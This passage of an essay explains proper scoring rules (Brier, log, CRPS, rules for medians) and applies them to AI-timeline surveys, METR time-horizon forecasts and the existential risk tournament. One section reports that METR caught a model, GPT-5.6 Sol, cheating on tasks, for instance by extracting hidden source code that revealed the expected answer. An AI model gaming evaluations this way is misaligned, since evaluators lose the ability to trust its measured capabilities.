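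The suitable measures are the strictly proper scoring rules, with a few technical conditions, and different rules can pick out different rivals. Suppose someone gives 5% to rain and 85% to no rain. If we add up the penalties for the two credences, these are the consistent forecasts that do better whatever the weather:

| Rule | Probabilities of rain that do better |
|---|---|
| Log | 8.7% to 10.1% |
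| Brier | 9.9% to 11.2% |
| Spherical | 10.2% to 11.5% |

No forecast does better under all three rules, because the log and spherical ranges don't overlap. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, attributes an objection based on this problem to Bronfman and to Pettigrew, who discusses it at length. If several measures are acceptable and a person hasn't adopted one, every alternative to their credences is worse in some circumstances under some acceptable measure. It is then unclear why they should change their mind. The comparison of A and C has the same problem, because requiring all the rules to agree leaves no winner.

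One reply is that a single measure is correct for everybody. Levinstein says this may be the most popular view among philosophers in the field, and that they usually choose the Brier score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of axioms from 2010 that allow only the Brier score, and a later set that allows every additive and continuous strictly proper rule. So the choice of rule depends on which axioms one accepts, as it did with Selten's neutrality.

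Another reply is that the measure reflects what each person values in their own beliefs. Levinstein also notes that answering Bronfman may not require narrowing the choice to one rule. In the rain example, dropping the spherical score is enough, since forecasts between 9.9% and 10.1% do better under both the Brier and log scores.

Levinstein's own proposal is that the correct scoring rule for a person depends on the decisions they expect to face. People know only roughly which decisions those will be, and a less accurate credence makes a bad decision more likely. Schervish's theorem shows that averaging the expected losses over the decisions a person might face gives a proper scoring rule.

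This gives up Joyce's aim, described in *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, of basing the constraints on accuracy on purely epistemic arguments that don't depend on anyone's preferences. But Levinstein can explain why proper rules are special, which is hard to do from the idea of accuracy alone. Absolute error, for example, seems a natural measure of distance from the truth. Yet when one ball is drawn from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball, it gives a total penalty of 1 to someone with a credence of zero in each colour, and 4/3 to someone with a credence of one third in each. A measure that adds up losses from decisions is automatically proper.

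On Levinstein's view, the right rule can also differ from one claim to another. Someone may have to act on a 1% risk that a dam will fail but only care whether a candidate is more likely than not to win an election. A tournament could allow for this by giving each question its own threshold weight before forecasting begins. Forecasters would still do best by reporting honestly, but the organisers would have to say in advance how they expect people to use each forecast.

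## Forecasts of dates and quantities in AI progress

Many forecasts about AI predict a date or a quantity instead of answering a yes/no question. In *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), for example, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. Other forecasters predict a benchmark score, or the length of the tasks that AI will be able to complete. We can break these forecasts into yes/no questions and reuse most of the earlier methods, but we also have to decide how much weight to give each date or quantity.

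### Turning a date into yes/no forecasts

A probability distribution over dates gives a forecast, for every date, of whether the event will have happened by then. Suppose J and K forecast the year in which AI reaches some milestone, and the year turns out to be 2029.

| By the end of | Outcome | J | K | J's Brier score | K's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | No | 10% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.25 |
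| 2028 | No | 30% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2029 | Yes | 60% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 2030 | Yes | 80% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2031 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2032 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.31 | 0.53 |

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) does the same sum with a cut-off at every moment instead of every year:

CRPS(F, t) = ∫ (F(s) − 1(s ≥ t))² ds.

Here F(s) is the forecast probability that the event happens by date s, t is the date when it happens, and 1(s ≥ t) is 1 from that date onwards and 0 before it. The result is in years, and for a forecaster who names one date with certainty, it is the number of years between that date and t.

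J has the better total, but K has the better log score, 0.92 to 1.20, because K gave 40% to the correct year and J gave it only 30%. The log score is unaffected by where they put their remaining probability, which was mostly on 2027 for K and on the years next to 2029 for J. For exact dates, the log score uses the forecast's density, which is the probability per year around the date.

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* points out that a forecast gets its best CRPS when the outcome falls at its median, however little probability it put there. The paper therefore disputes the common claim that the CRPS rewards forecasters for putting probability close to the outcome. For example, a forecaster who expects either rapid progress or a long stall might spread 50% evenly over the four years from the start of 2026 and 50% evenly over the four years from the start of 2038. If the milestone arrives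 at the start of 2028, in the middle of the first period, their CRPS is 3.17 years. If it arrives at the start of 2034, which they had ruled out, their CRPS is better, at 2.67 years, although their log score is infinitely bad.

Ehm and colleagues show that the CRPS is a double sum of elementary scores, with equal weight on every cut-off date and every decision threshold. Changing either set of weights gives other proper rules, so we could check whether one forecaster is ahead at every date and threshold. But that check wouldn't cover the log score. Suppose AI reaches two milestones in 2028. One forecaster gives the first milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 90% chance by the end of 2028, and gives the second 40% and 60%. A rival gives the first 10% and 60%, and the second 40% and 90%. At each cut-off, both forecasters gave the same two probabilities to events with the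 same outcome, so they tie under every proper yes/no rule. But the first forecaster gave 2028 a probability of 80% for one milestone and 20% for the other, while the rival gave it 50% for both, so their average log scores are 0.92 and 0.69, where lower is better.

### Too wide or too narrow

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* also has an example in which the CRPS and the log score disagree in expectation. In terms of dates, suppose the true distribution is a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of one year. Two forecasters get its centre right, but one doubles the standard deviation and the other halves it.

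| Forecast standard deviation | Expected log score | Expected CRPS, years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.737 | 0.656 |
| 6 months | 2.226 | 0.610 |
| 1 year (correct) | 1.419 | 0.564 |

The log score favours the wide forecast and the CRPS favours the narrow one. Nearly a third of outcomes fall more than two of the narrow forecast's standard deviations from its centre. The log penalty grows with the square of the distance from the centre, while the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to it. The spherical score gives the two forecasts exactly the same score. A squared-error score based on the density, rather than on cut-offs as the CRPS is, favours the wide one, so two extensions of the Brier score can disagree. According to the paper, this is only one example, and none of these rules always favours wide forecasts or narrow ones.

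The yes/no forecasts help explain the disagreement. At every cut-off except the centre, the wide forecast is too close to 50% and the narrow one is too far from it, so neither can beat the other under every proper scoring rule.

### Uncertain questions count for more

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, point out a further problem with averaging the CRPS over several questions. For two quantities with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, they find that the average CRPS is much more sensitive to relative errors on the second. The next table applies this to two forecasters who get both centres right, and shows how much each loses in total over the two questions compared with perfect forecasts.

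| First question (true SD 0.1) | Second question (true SD 1) | Extra CRPS | Extra log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | SD twice too large | 0.092 | 0.318 |
| SD three times too large | Correct | 0.027 | 0.654 |

The second forecaster made the larger relative error but gets the better CRPS, because that error was on the more predictable question. In a tournament that scored dates in years, a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) could outweigh many questions about the next benchmark result because its plausible dates span decades.

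A common remedy is to divide the average score by that of a reference forecast. Bolin and Wallin note that this generally makes the score improper, so they propose a *scaled CRPS*, which measures errors relative to the spread the forecaster expected and adds a penalty for expecting a large spread. This score is proper and, like the log score, ranks the first forecaster in the table ahead. They don't recommend scaling everywhere. If a model predicts cases of a disease in each county, errors in large counties should probably count for more because they affect more people. Similarly, someone who loses money for every month a technology is late has good reason to measure errors in months.

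### Hours or doublings

The unit also affects the weights when every question is about the same quantity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the *time horizon*. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon by how long tasks take a human expert. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert three hours.

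Suppose one forecaster gives 50% to a horizon of one hour and 50% to four hours, a second gives 50% to four hours and 50% to eight, and the answer is four. The first forecaster's cumulative probability is off by 0.5 between one hour and four, so the CRPS is 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 hours. The second forecaster's CRPS is 0.5² × 4 = 1 hour. But if we measure the horizon in doublings, four hours is two doublings from one hour and one from eight. The scores become 0.50 and 0.25, so the second forecaster has the better (lower) score.

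The yes/no forecasts and their Brier scores haven't changed. The CRPS weights every hour equally when time is measured in hours, and every doubling equally on a logarithmic scale. The log score ties the two forecasters in either unit, since both gave 50% to the answer. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* proves that no smooth one-to-one change of units affects differences in log score, because the change multiplies both forecasts' densities at the outcome by the same factor. Such a change can reverse a CRPS ranking. In the paper's example, the CRPS can favour one forecast of wind speed but the other when the same forecasts are expressed as wind power, which depends on the cube of the speed.

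It is tempting to treat the logarithmic scale as the natural one for time horizons. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR itself estimates a horizon by fitting a model's success rate to the logarithm of human task time. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If we want equal steps to mean equal progress, logarithms don't achieve that either. (Fithian's revised horizons also predicted results better than the originals did under several proper scoring rules.)

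### Comparing medians under every rule

Surveys often ask only for a median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. For these forecasts, we can avoid choosing a unit. Ehm and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, every rule that rewards an honest median has the form

S(x, y) = ½ |g(x) − g(y)|,

where x is the forecast, y is the outcome, and g is any function that never decreases. If g leaves its input unchanged, the penalty is half the absolute error in hours. If g is the logarithm, it is half the absolute error in log-hours.

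The simplest choice of g is a single step at some value θ. The penalty is ½ if the forecast and the outcome are on opposite sides of θ, and zero otherwise. This is the loss of someone who makes an even-money bet that the outcome will exceed θ whenever the forecast does. All the other rules are weighted sums of these penalties, as with the elementary scores for yes/no events. To check whether one forecaster dominates another, we count how often each was on the wrong side of θ, for every value of θ. The counts change only at a forecast or an outcome, so we need to check only finitely many values.

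Here are two forecasters' medians for the same time horizon, in hours, at the end of four quarters:

| Quarter | Outcome | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

M was closer in the third quarter, but L still dominates M over the four quarters, because there is no θ for which L was on the wrong side more often than M. For θ between 4 and 5 hours, for example, L was on the wrong side in the third quarter and M was in the fourth, so they tie.

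This comparison holds under any increasing change of units, because seven hours is more than four hours whether we count in hours, minutes or doublings. Switching to log-hours only replaces one non-decreasing g with another, and the comparison already covers them all. Forecasts of an average, unlike forecasts of a median, can depend on the scale. Someone who gives equal chances to 1, 4 and 64 hours has a median of 4 hours on either scale, but their average is 23 hours when computed in hours and 6.3 hours when computed in log-hours and converted back.

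Ehm and colleagues also prove that moving a forecast towards the true median, without passing it, never raises its expected penalty under any of these rules. The rules score only the median, so a forecaster who is almost certain of four hours gets the same score as one who thinks anything from ten minutes to a week is possible, if both have a median of four hours. Someone who needs to prepare for a 10% chance of very long horizons should ask for the 90th percentile instead. Ehm and colleagues give a similar test for percentiles, in which the penalties for being too high and too low differ.

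### The 2026 survey of task lengths

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve on METR's benchmark by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3.0 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began.

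On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's median was therefore already too low. Unless METR lowers that estimate, the final answer will be at least 3.1 hours, which leaves these possibilities:

| Final answer | Same order under every rule for medians | Order depends on the rule |
|---|---|---|
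| 3.1 to 3.4 hours | Experts ahead of superforecasters | The public against either group |
| 3.4 to 3.5 hours | Experts ahead of the public | Superforecasters against either group |
| 3.5 hours or more | Superforecasters, then experts, then the public | None |

If the answer is 3.5 hours or more, all three medians are on the same side of it, and every rule gives the same order. If the answer falls between two medians, either group can come out ahead, depending on the choice of g. Scoring in familiar units would rarely change the order here, because the medians are so close together. For the public and the superforecasters, hours and log-hours give different winners only if the answer falls within a window of about 35 seconds.

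Even a unanimous ranking would be based on one question, so it would be weak evidence of who forecasts better in general. A fourth group that had guessed 50 hours would beat all three if the answer were 60.

A second question in the survey, which asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, adds little independent evidence. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters gave both the highest forecast for 2026 and the earliest date, so fast progress on METR's benchmark would put them first on both questions. Anyone who answered after 8 May could also have known about the Mythos result, which further complicates the comparison.

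### Milestones that AI hasn't reached yet

We may have to wait decades to fully score a forecast of a date. Scoring only the milestones that AI has already reached avoids the wait, but it favours people who forecast early dates, because it leaves out the milestones that arrive late.

In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) demonstrate the problem with 10,000 simulated products that fail after six months on average. Three of their forecasters have the same good information. One uses it correctly, one expects failures too early, and one expects them too late. A fourth has less information but uses it correctly. The table shows average CRPS in months.

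| Forecaster | All failures | Only failures in the first 4 months | All products, cut-offs up to 6 months | All products, cut-offs up to 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good information, correct | 0.495 | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Good information, too early | 0.576 | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
| Good information, too late | 1.001 | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |
| Less information, correct | 0.949 | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |

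After four months, only about 21% of the products have failed. If only those are scored, the forecaster who expects failures too early beats the one who is right. The solution, shown in the last two columns, is to keep every product and add up Brier scores only for cut-offs that have already passed. A product that is still working counts as a "no" at each of them. This version of the CRPS is proper for the part of the forecast it covers, and it ranks the correct, well-informed forecaster first.

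The log score has a similar version. If the event has happened, the forecaster gets the usual penalty for the date it happened. If it hasn't, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave that it would not happen by the time of scoring.

The ranking of imperfect forecasters can still depend on when scoring stops. The forecaster who expects failures too late beats the less informed one at six months but loses at twelve. Taggart and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the average Brier score at each cut-off. In their plot, the two forecasters' curves cross between 6.5 and 7 months, so people planning for the first six months should prefer the one who expects failures too late. Organisers should fix both the cut-off and the scoring rule in advance.

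These scores also work if the milestone may never happen, which matters for the survey's question about AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *If that happens*, experts gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If we treat these figures as one person's forecast and multiply them by 80%, we get 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the conditional median. If there is still no AGI at the end of 2039, this forecast has a Brier score of 0.04 at that cut-off, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

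Median forecasts can also be scored before the outcome is known. We replace any forecast or outcome later than the stopping date with the stopping date, which is equivalent to using a g that is constant after that date. If the stopping date is the end of 2029 and no model has an eight-hour horizon by then, the superforecasters' median of 2028 is penalized, while the experts' median of 2030 and the public's of 2037 both get a penalty of zero.

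Taggart and colleagues prove that no such method exists for forecasts of the average date. Two people can agree on the probability of a milestone at every date up to 2035 and still forecast different average dates, because one of them thinks it could take a century if it hasn't happened by then. We can't learn which of them is right from anything that happens before 2035.

### When the outcome depends on how we measure it

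All these methods assume that we know the answer once the date arrives. For AI capabilities, that can be a bigger problem than the choice of rule. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same setup. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of its 50% time horizon depends on what we do with those attempts:

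| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

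Suppose one person had forecast 12 hours and another 100. If cheating counts as failure, the 12-hour forecast wins under every rule for medians. If it counts as success, the 100-hour forecast wins under every rule. A comparison that holds for every scoring rule and every unit can therefore still be reversed by a decision about cheating. (These are 50% horizons, so they don't settle the survey question, which is about 80%.)

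Even a small revision to the benchmark could reorder the groups in the survey, because the experts' and superforecasters' medians are only six minutes apart. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another METR update on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

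Horizons on real work may differ too. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart. A forecast of slow progress could therefore score badly against METR's benchmark but well against OpenAI's internal measure.

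A forecasting question should therefore specify which version of the benchmark counts, how to treat cheating, and what happens if somebody later revises the result. Where the answer is an estimate, we can also check whether the ranking holds across its whole confidence interval. With cheating counted as failure, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is 5 to 40 hours. A forecast of 50 hours beats one of 100 for any true value in that range, but whether 12 beats 30 depends on the true value.

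## Low-probability risks and questions that have not resolved

Forecasts of METR's time horizons can be checked against new results every few months, but forecasts of disasters mostly concern events that don't happen, and nobody could score a forecast of human extinction if extinction occurred. When events are this rare, one forecaster can score better than another under every proper rule, and we may still learn very little from the scores about which of them is right.

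### One in a thousand or one in a hundred

Suppose one forecaster says 0.1% on each of N unrelated risk questions, and another says 1% on each. The choice between them matters only to users with thresholds θ between the two forecasts, who act on every question if they follow the 1% forecaster and on none if they follow the other. If k events happen, the 1% forecaster's average loss minus the 0.1% forecaster's is

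(N − k)θ/N − k(1 − θ)/N = θ − k/N.

Users with thresholds below the observed frequency k/N do better with the 1% forecaster, and users with thresholds above it do better with the 0.1% forecaster.

If no events occur, k/N is zero and the 0.1% forecaster dominates in the sample, however many questions there are. Dominance alone is therefore weak evidence about who is right. If every risk is really 1%, ten questions will pass without an event 90% of the time, compared with 99% if every risk is 0.1%. With a true risk of 1%, the chance of seeing no events doesn't fall below 5% until there are 299 questions.

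A formal test can also give wrong results when events are rare. After ten questions without an event, the sign-randomization test gives a p-value of 1/1,024 for the null hypothesis that the 1% forecaster dominates. But if the true probability of every event is 1%, that null hypothesis is true, and the test rejects it 90% of the time. The test relies on large samples, and when events are rare, a sample is large enough only if it contains a fair number of them.

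If exactly one event happens, the result depends on N:

| Number of questions | Better on Brier | Better on log | Dominance in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% forecaster |
| 101 to 181 | 1% | 1% | Neither |
| 182 to 255 | 0.1% | 1% | Neither |
| 256 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.1% | Neither |
| 1,000 or more | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% forecaster |

The two rules switch at different points because they weigh one event against one non-event differently:

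| | Lead of the 1% forecaster if the event happens | Lead of the 0.1% forecaster if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0179 | 0.000099 |
| Log | 2.303 | 0.00905 |

Suppose one forecaster gives every question a 1% probability and another gives 0.1%. One event offsets the 0.1% forecaster's advantage on about 181 non-events under the Brier score and about 254 under the log score. With one event in 200 questions, the Brier score therefore favors the 0.1% forecaster and the log score favors the 1% forecaster. The better forecaster for a user also depends on the threshold t above which that user acts. If each false alarm carries a loss of t and each miss a loss of 1 − t, a user with a threshold of 0.3% has a total loss of 0.60 with the 1% forecaster and 1.00 with the 0.1% forecaster. For a user with a threshold of 0.8%, the losses are 1.59 and 0.99.

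### How many observations rare events require

Earthquake researchers regularly face this problem when they divide a region into small bins and forecast the probability of at least one earthquake in each. In a simplified case, Serafini and colleagues compared a forecast of 0.1% for each of 10,000 bins, which implies ten earthquakes on average, with a forecast of about 0.033% for each, which implies 3.3. They preferred one forecast only if the confidence interval for the expected score difference excluded zero.

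| True probability | Rule | Prefers 0.1% | Prefers 0.033% | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Brier | 21% | 0.05% | 79% |
| 0.1% | Log | 30% | 0.05% | 70% |
| 0.033% | Brier | 0% | 15% | 85% |
| 0.033% | Log | 0% | 15% | 85% |

So even with 10,000 observations and a threefold difference between the forecasts, the comparison is usually inconclusive. By the same method, the Brier score needs roughly 60,000 bins to have an 80% chance of picking the 0.1% forecast when it is correct. A tenfold difference is easier to detect, and if 1% is correct, about 3,000 questions would usually be enough to prefer it to 0.1%. These figures assume that the events are independent, and risks that share a cause would require more questions.

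The log score does slightly better when 0.1% is correct because it needs fewer earthquakes to favour the higher forecast. The two forecasts score equally at about 6.1 earthquakes per 10,000 bins under the log score and 6.7 under the Brier score. After 12 earthquakes, the lower end of the confidence interval for the true rate is about 6.2 per 10,000 bins, which is above the break-even rate for the log score but below the one for the Brier score.

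A larger sample wouldn't correct the ranking errors of an improper rule. Some researchers have ranked earthquake forecasts with the *parimutuel gambling score*, which treats forecasters as gamblers who share out each other's stakes. Serafini and colleagues compared each forecast separately with a reference forecast of 0.5% when the true probability was 0.1%. Based on winnings against the reference, the incorrect 0.033% forecast came out ahead 33% of the time, and the correct one almost never did. They recommend checking, before any data arrive, whether a rule could distinguish the forecasts with the expected number of events.

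### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people look for whoever saw it coming. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the economists who became famous for predicting the financial crisis of 2007–08. It also describes the aftermath of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted three years later.

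Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened rewards alarmism. On those questions, a forecaster who said 1% beats one who said 0.1% under every proper rule, and one who always says 100% beats both, even if there were a million other questions on which nothing happened.

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes to show the same effect for forecasts of a quantity. The first forecaster knows everything that can be known in advance and uses it correctly. The second knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes. The third, the "extremist", has the first forecaster's information but shifts every forecast upward by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome.

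| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | Log, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% | Log, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

The extremist forecaster is by far the worst overall but ranks first when only the highest outcomes are scored. If the informed forecaster can predict outcomes well enough, though, the extremist loses even on the highest outcomes.

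Both scores are proper, but they stop being proper when their weight depends on the outcome. Suppose a yes/no event has probability p, and we count the penalty w times as heavily if the event happens. The forecaster then does best by reporting

wp / (wp + 1 − p).

If an event has a probability p of 1%, and forecasts of events that happen get w = 10 times the weight of forecasts of events that don't, the best report is 9.2%. Dropping all the non-events is equivalent to making w infinite, which raises the best report to 100%.

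Threshold-weighted rules avoid this because their weights depend on the user's threshold, not on the outcome. Someone who cares about small risks can put most of the weight on thresholds below 1% and still score every question, so false alarms are penalized. For forecasts of quantities, the *threshold-weighted CRPS* puts the weight on certain cut-offs instead. To emphasize high outcomes, it adds up the Brier scores for cut-offs above some high value, whether or not the outcome is high. In the simulation, with weight only on cut-offs in the top 5%, the fully informed forecaster scores 0.018, the one who knows the long-run distribution scores 0.019, and the extremist scores 0.575.

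These weighted rules can focus on extremes without rewarding exaggeration, but they don't reduce the amount of data required. Lerch and colleagues ran simulations in which one forecast was the true distribution. Tests based on the ordinary log score were about as powerful as tests based on weighted scores, and sometimes much more so. This makes sense because the difference in total log score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test can separate two fully specified distributions better than one based on that ratio.

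### What the existential risk tournament has shown so far

The largest set of forecasts about catastrophic risk comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

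The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results in AI. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are benchmarks for mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
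| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat these as four events that happened, no proper scoring rule would put the superforecasters ahead, because the experts gave the higher probability every time. The experts' average Brier score is 0.584, against 0.819 for the superforecasters, and their average log score is 1.55, against 2.60. These scores are for each group's combined forecasts, and comparing the average scores of individual members could give a different result.

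But this is also a comparison on events that happened, which is what Lerch and colleagues warn about. AI progress was faster than both groups expected in all four cases, so anyone who had simply predicted faster progress would have done better still. Where technology moved slowly, the order was reversed:

| Quantity in 2024 | Outcome | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
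| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

In each row, both medians are on the same side of the outcome and the superforecasters' median is closer, so the superforecasters score better under every proper scoring rule for medians. The AI and climate experts both expected faster change than the superforecasters, but this improved only the AI experts' scores.

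Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant. The summary doesn't include the scoring rule used to calculate that figure. Another rule could easily reverse such a small gap, but we would have to re-score the groups' forecasts on every question to find out.

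Individual forecasters also failed to beat an algorithm that always predicts no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. The 0.1% forecaster has the same advantage when such events don't happen, and that advantage is equally weak evidence that the risks were that low.

So far, the resolved questions can't be used to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust, because the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on the various long-term risks were all close to zero.

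The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and the experts 9%. Once the question resolves, every strictly proper rule will rank the two groups the same way on it. Before then, which group has the better expected score can depend on the rule. The break-even probability is 5% for the Brier score and 3.7% for the log score, so for someone who thinks the probability is 4%, the superforecasters have the better expected Brier score and the experts have the better expected log score.

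### When no outcome can settle the question

The tournament pays accuracy prizes for its 2024 and 2030 questions after those dates, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). That can't work for human extinction by 2100, because nobody would be left to pay or collect if it happened. A forecaster's penalty therefore counts only if extinction doesn't happen. This makes w zero in the formula for outcome weights, so the best report is 0% whatever the forecaster believes. The forecaster's dilemma is reversed, because complacency is rewarded instead of alarmism. If anyone is left to add up the scores, the forecaster who gave the lowest probability of extinction ranks first under every strictly proper rule.

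Conditional forecasts have a milder version of this problem. Suppose two people each forecast the risk of a serious AI accident if governments sign a treaty and if they don't. Only one of each person's forecasts can be tested. If governments never sign and both people gave the same risk without a treaty, they tie under every proper scoring rule, however much they disagree about the risk with one. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right for conditions that can occur once it has been made, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right for those that can't.

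We can score a conditional forecast if its condition is met and discard it otherwise. Honesty still gives the best expected score if the forecast doesn't affect whether the condition is met, but lying can give a better one if it does. Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two policies has the lower forecast risk of an accident, and the true risks are 40% and 95%. If the forecaster reports both risks honestly, the government adopts the first policy and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). If the forecaster instead claims that an accident is certain under the first policy and honestly reports 95% for the second, the government adopts the second and the expected score improves to 0.05. The lie also improves the expected log score, from 0.67 to 0.20. The false claim is never tested because the government doesn't adopt the first policy.

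### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can also prove wrong because people act on it. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of many Covid-19 cases that leads to social distancing and so to few cases. In an extreme version, the government imposes distancing whenever the forecast probability of an outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. No forecast can then be correct, because an outbreak follows any forecast of 50% or less and never follows a higher one.

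A warning of 90% prevents the outbreak and receives a Brier penalty of 0.81. A forecast of 50% lets the outbreak happen and receives a penalty of 0.25, the lowest available. If a second forecaster had privately said 20% while the government acted on the public warning of 90%, the second forecaster would win under every strictly proper rule. Without the warning, there would have been an outbreak, and the second forecaster would have lost under every such rule. When the rules agree, we know which forecaster was closer to the outcome, but not how much one of them changed it.

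Boeken and colleagues suggest asking for forecasts that are conditional on the response. The forecaster in the Covid example could say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both statements remain correct after publication, because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the government's decision. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for different emission scenarios.

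Conditioning ensures that a correct forecast exists, but the two-policy example shows that an ordinary proper rule may still reward a different forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove a general impossibility result of this kind and propose two remedies. The first is to align the forecaster's interests with the decision maker's. If the forecaster's pay depends on whether there is an accident, they no longer gain by steering the government towards the 95% policy. Adding a suitably scaled, strictly proper score also gives them a reason to be accurate.

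In the second remedy, Boeken and colleagues score forecasts by an unbiased estimate of their distance from the true distribution. The expected Brier score is (x − p)² + p(1 − p), and their score estimates only the first term. Forecasters normally can't influence the second term, but one who can influence p may reduce it by making the outcome more predictable. For example, if the same forecast leads to two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂, the product (x − y₁)(x − y₂) has an expected value of (x − p)² and can be used as the score. This could work for traffic forecasts, where similar situations recur, but a government usually observes the result of a treaty only once.

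### Grading forecasters against each other

*Reciprocal scoring* grades forecasters without waiting for an outcome, based on how well they predict another group's forecasts. For example, a forecaster who reports x might receive a penalty of (x − m)², where m is the other group's median. If each group expects the other to be well informed and to work hard, a forecaster with no special knowledge of the other group has good reason to estimate the true probability and report it.

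*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that, on questions that do resolve, scoring people on their predictions of other forecasters' answers evaluates them almost as well as scoring them against outcomes. But that finding depends on the crowd being fairly accurate, which nobody can check for extinction by 2100. Under this scoring, a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% but knows that the other group will say 1% does best by reporting 1%.

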